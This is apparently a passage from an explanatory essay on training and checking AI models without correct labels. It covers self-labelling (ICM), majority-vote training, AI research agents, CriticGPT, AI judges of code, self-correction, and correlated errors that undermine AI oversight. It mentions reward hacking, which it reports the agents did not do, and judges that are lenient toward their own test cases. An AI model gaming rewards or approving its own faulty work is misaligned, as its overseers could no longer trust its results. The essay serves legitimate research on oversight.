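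U(D) = α × (sum of ln P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

The probabilities come from a model trained only to predict text. The first term, weighted by α, is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct.

The researchers illustrate this with four statements: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. The rule against contradictions requires exactly one "true" in each opposing pair but does not determine which. The sensible labelling scores highest because the model has learned from ordinary language that "honesty" and "correct code" go together and that both are more harmless than the alternatives. Contrast-consistent search had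 no way to choose which statement in each pair to label "true".

Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, resolving contradictions as it goes. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

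The table shows the percentage of correct judgements after training on the model's own agreement, after training on other labels, and with contrast-consistent search (CCS). The mathematics task used Llama 3.1 8B, and the other two used Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
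| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

ICM nearly matched the benchmark's correct labels on the first two tasks. On the third, it beat individual people's labels, as judged by a majority of four people. It was also right about 80% of the time when guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with 60% for five human annotators.

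The researchers at first suspected that correct labels had leaked into the experiment. They repeated it with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the result with separate code and another model. They could not rule out that Llama had seen the benchmarks, but they also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with data the model could not have seen.

ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and a scoring model trained on these labels supplied the rewards for training the assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's scoring models, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standard, which may itself be flawed.

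The researchers state that ICM fails when the concept is not "salient" to the original model, as with the preference for poems about the sun. Ordinary notions of truth and helpfulness are salient to the model because many of its training texts use them. The researchers therefore still want people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

The instruction narrows down the tasks the user might have in mind, and the model uses what it learned from human text to find the most natural interpretation of what remains. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which gives a theoretical account of training a model on its own agreement, treats the original model as the best available prior, a starting belief about which behaviour is likely. It calls the full process semi-supervised because the model first learns from a vast amount of human text and the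 search then uses no labels.

### Drawing out ability or adding it

These results may mean that training without correct answers only draws out abilities a model already has. A prompt produced most of the gain that random rewards did, and ICM failed when the model had no reason to consider the right concept. The *TTRL* experiments also support this reading. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, and a lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain why it did worse on the easier problems.

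The model's responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, so many probably reached the limit before they were finished. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of these problems. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%, a much smaller gain. Zuo and colleagues say that the method fails when the model has too little prior knowledge of the task.

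They nevertheless argue that training can take a model beyond its starting point. After training, the 1.5B model's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. A model that had only learned to copy those votes could not have exceeded their accuracy. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others.

Both observations fit the first reading too. A model that learns to finish its responses in time will produce better votes on the next round, and the habit will carry over to other tests. But practice can also make a skill more reliable, which is a real improvement. A model that knows how to find a median but sometimes forgets to sort the list could learn from its own majority answers to sort every time.

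The arithmetic experiment offers a way to tell the readings apart. Training with correct rewards made Qwen2.5-Math 7B more accurate on average than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, which is good evidence of added ability. Training with random or deliberately wrong rewards did not. Wu and colleagues did not test an ordinary majority vote on these problems, so the experiment does not show whether agreement alone could do the same.

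## People and models as judges of work that has no test

A majority vote requires short answers that a program can compare. A research paper has no such answer, and whoever requests the paper can rarely write down in advance what would make it good. The last resort is a judge, a person or model that reads the finished work and decides whether it is acceptable. For example, security firms rated the severity of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found, which a memory check could not do.

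A judge can use knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose the manager of a shoe shop asks for the median size sold and gets 37.25, the average of 37 and 37.5. A crash check would accept this answer, but she will reject it because no such size exists, even though she never said that the answer had to be a real size.

A model that judges the same output can rely only on the prompt and what it learned in training. It may detect the problem if the prompt mentions shoes, but if the prompt contains only the word "median", it will probably apply the usual convention and accept 37.25. In Mughal and Bilal's terms, the authority for that verdict comes from the model's own knowledge rather than the manager's request.

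### Two research questions, two rejections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. These graders had spent months on the questions, and the agents could not find the answers online.

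One question was whether researchers can break a model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for experiments.

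The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, typeset complete papers and supplied code to reproduce their results. When four rented machines kept restarting, one agent traced the fault to a missing system folder. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable text. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents reported negative results instead of inventing positive ones.

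The personality paper scored 2 ("Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the TabPFN paper scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). The table lists some of the faults and what a check would need to detect them.

| Fault | What a check would need |
|---|---|
| Both papers ran onto a tenth page | The conference's limit of nine pages |
| An agent tried a few signals from inside TabPFN, then claimed that none could work | An understanding of what the experiments can support |
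| An agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | An understanding of what the measure is for |
| The five personality traits seemed hand-picked | Knowledge of better-founded ways to choose them |
| The proposed detector closely resembled published methods | Knowledge of those methods |

A short script could have caught the extra page. The other faults cause no error message. For example, a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count of those words rises and the code reports it correctly. The reviewer objected that such a count may exaggerate how much control the method gives over the trait.

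Model judges raised many of these objections. Each agent could send its paper to a second model that saw only the finished document and a review form. On TabPFN, this reviewer wrote that six failed statistics did not establish "no advantage", which is close to the human reviewer's main complaint. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half their model budget unused.

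This record does not show that the model reviewer can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. An outside reviewing tool wrongly recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned that recommendation in their final reports.

Two cases can show that such failures happen, but not how often. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail on both one time in four. The reviewers also knew that a model had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. One of them said, in an aside he would have left out of a formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". He may have been applying a specification that the agent never received.

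Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw many of the same failures. The detailed objections are stronger evidence than the two scores because other experts can examine the reasons.

Human verdicts on research are unreliable too. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. But the two reviewers here did not consider the agents' papers borderline.

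### Model critics for code

Judging code is easier to study than judging research, because researchers can plant a bug and see whether the judge finds it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review programs. CriticGPT receives a request and a program, and comments on particular lines.

In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only in the folder `/safedir`. Its program checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`, so it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir_private`. This mistake doesn't cause a crash, but CriticGPT, which had the request, pointed it out. CriticGPT also exaggerated several smaller issues, such as the function opening files only for reading.

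The researchers used two kinds of bug, inserted and natural. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had already noticed. The people who graded the critiques could compare them with the descriptions.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Critics found about 54% of the inserted bugs even in the 10% of cases that most misled a separate model trained to detect tampering. On natural bugs, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. They preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT's help to those by people alone 60.4% of the time. A contractor had noticed every natural bug in the test, so the test doesn't measure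 how many errors people and critics both miss.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but reported fewer false ones.

The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem, and a critique may persuade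 a reader even when it is wrong.

A harder experiment used contest problems, where tests could establish which program was right. Contractors saw one program that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running either. The critics' comments did not significantly help them choose correctly.

### Newer judges reject too much correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged, without running any tests, whether a program met its description. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6% or 7% of the faulty programs, but it rejected a moderate to high share of the correct ones. Such false alarms were common across the models, and more elaborate prompts made the problem worse. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found the same pattern in an experiment with only correct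 programs.

These false alarms matter most when the code is usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 programs are correct, and a judge rejects 94% of the faulty ones and 30% of the correct ones. It will reject about 9 faulty programs and 27 correct ones, so about three in four rejections will be wrong. An agent that tries to fix every rejected program may break more programs than it repairs.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that every judge it tested underrated human-written code, while judges tended to overrate code written by models. Misread statements caused 19% of the wrong rejections. In a few cases, though, the judge correctly rejected a program that had passed only because the tests were unreliable.

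Models can be too lenient with their own work. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), the model QwQ-32B judged official test cases with up to 90% accuracy. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong cases.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

A user can also ask a model to review its own answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps when the model gets no outside feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

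| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct, as earlier studies had done, so a review could never make a correct answer wrong. Under this rule, even random changes would raise the score on multiple-choice questions such as the common-sense ones. They concluded that the gains in the earlier studies had come from using the key.

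GPT-4 answered only 200 questions of each kind, so its first drop in mathematics was eight questions. The drop also depended on how the request was worded. After one review, GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points in mathematics with one prompt but only half a point with another.

Simple arithmetic shows why reviews can do harm. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, d the share of right answers that the review spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

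accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f,

which is higher than a only if (1 − a)f > ad. With a = 0.955, fixing half of the wrong answers adds 2.25 points, but spoiling just 2.4% of the right ones cancels the gain. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found a matching pattern on questions that combine several facts. For those of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong, and often did harm when half or more were right.

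Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning and often check themselves before they answer. Much of this checking seems to change little. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ mostly repeat their earlier reasoning after reaching a first answer. *FoE* (2026) describes "fake correction", in which a model rewords a faulty step but continues with the same faulty logic. Fake correction and refusing to correct an error were more common than true correction in a model's later solutions to the same problem.

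Training on reflection can still be useful. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that models trained on examples with more reflection gave more correct first answers, but became little better at fixing wrong ones. Examples where reflection fixed an error were no more useful than those where it confirmed a correct answer.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that a second pass without outside feedback improved results on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning and word games, although stronger models sometimes gained little. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds in general. The gains were most consistent on tasks where answers are easy to verify, probably because the request contains a rule that the model can apply to its answer. A request for a sentence with exactly twelve words contains such a rule, unlike a request for an interesting research paper.

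### When the judge shares the mistake

Using a different model as the judge seems an obvious way to avoid leniency towards one's own work. But two models may have learned the same misconception. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how alike two models are with

κ = (O − E)/(1 − E).

O is how often the models give the same answer, and E is how often they would do so if they were equally accurate but independent. If they answer questions with m options and are right with probabilities a and b, then

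E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1).

The full version uses the probabilities the models assign each option. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they agree completely.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options, and each gets 80 right. Independent models would agree on about 65. These two agree on 76, so κ is about 0.31:

| Result | Questions |
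|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only the judge right | 10 |
| Only the other model right | 10 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 |

If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, it misses 6 of the other model's 20 errors and rejects 10 of its 80 correct answers. If the two models' errors were independent, the judge would miss only about one. The judge's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show how useful a judge is for a particular model.

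Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so a judge from another company is not much more independent. The programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote separately also shared errors.

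Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the rest, or because some answer keys contain mistakes. If a key is wrong, all the models that know the true answer are marked wrong together, which would also make accurate models look more alike.

Kim and colleagues then used the models as judges by treating one model's answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

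Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges read free-text answers and had to rely on their own knowledge. Across nine judges and 39 models, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

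These are correlations, and the researchers could not make a model less similar to the judge without changing its abilities. They also compared 130 models and found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, model judges will become less useful for catching the errors that are hardest for people to notice.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

One argument for model judges is that a judge need not be able to do the work. It is hard to find a route through a large network that visits every point once and returns to the start, but easy to check a proposed route. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) showed that a small model could learn to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to find them. The paper also proves that a model can rank correct answers above wrong ones while its chance of producing a correct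 answer grows by no more than a fixed factor.

But a valid route has an exact definition, so a short program could check one without a model. The advantage of judging answers over producing them is less certain for facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this advantage to the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. The paper cites an earlier study that found no advantage on one set of factual questions, but disputes that this rules one out for facts in general. It also mentions work on other tasks where models seem better at producing answers than at judging them.

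The contest experiment with CriticGPT shows another limit. The researchers sampled many programs to find one that solved each hard problem, but they used only one critique per program. Even if judging a program was easier per attempt than writing one, it may have needed more computation than one critique used. They did not test whether more computation would have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues see signs that judging research is easier than doing it, because their model reviewer kept finding faults that the agents could not repair. They suggest that a reliable reviewer could supply rewards for training better research agents, but they cannot say how accurate theirs was.
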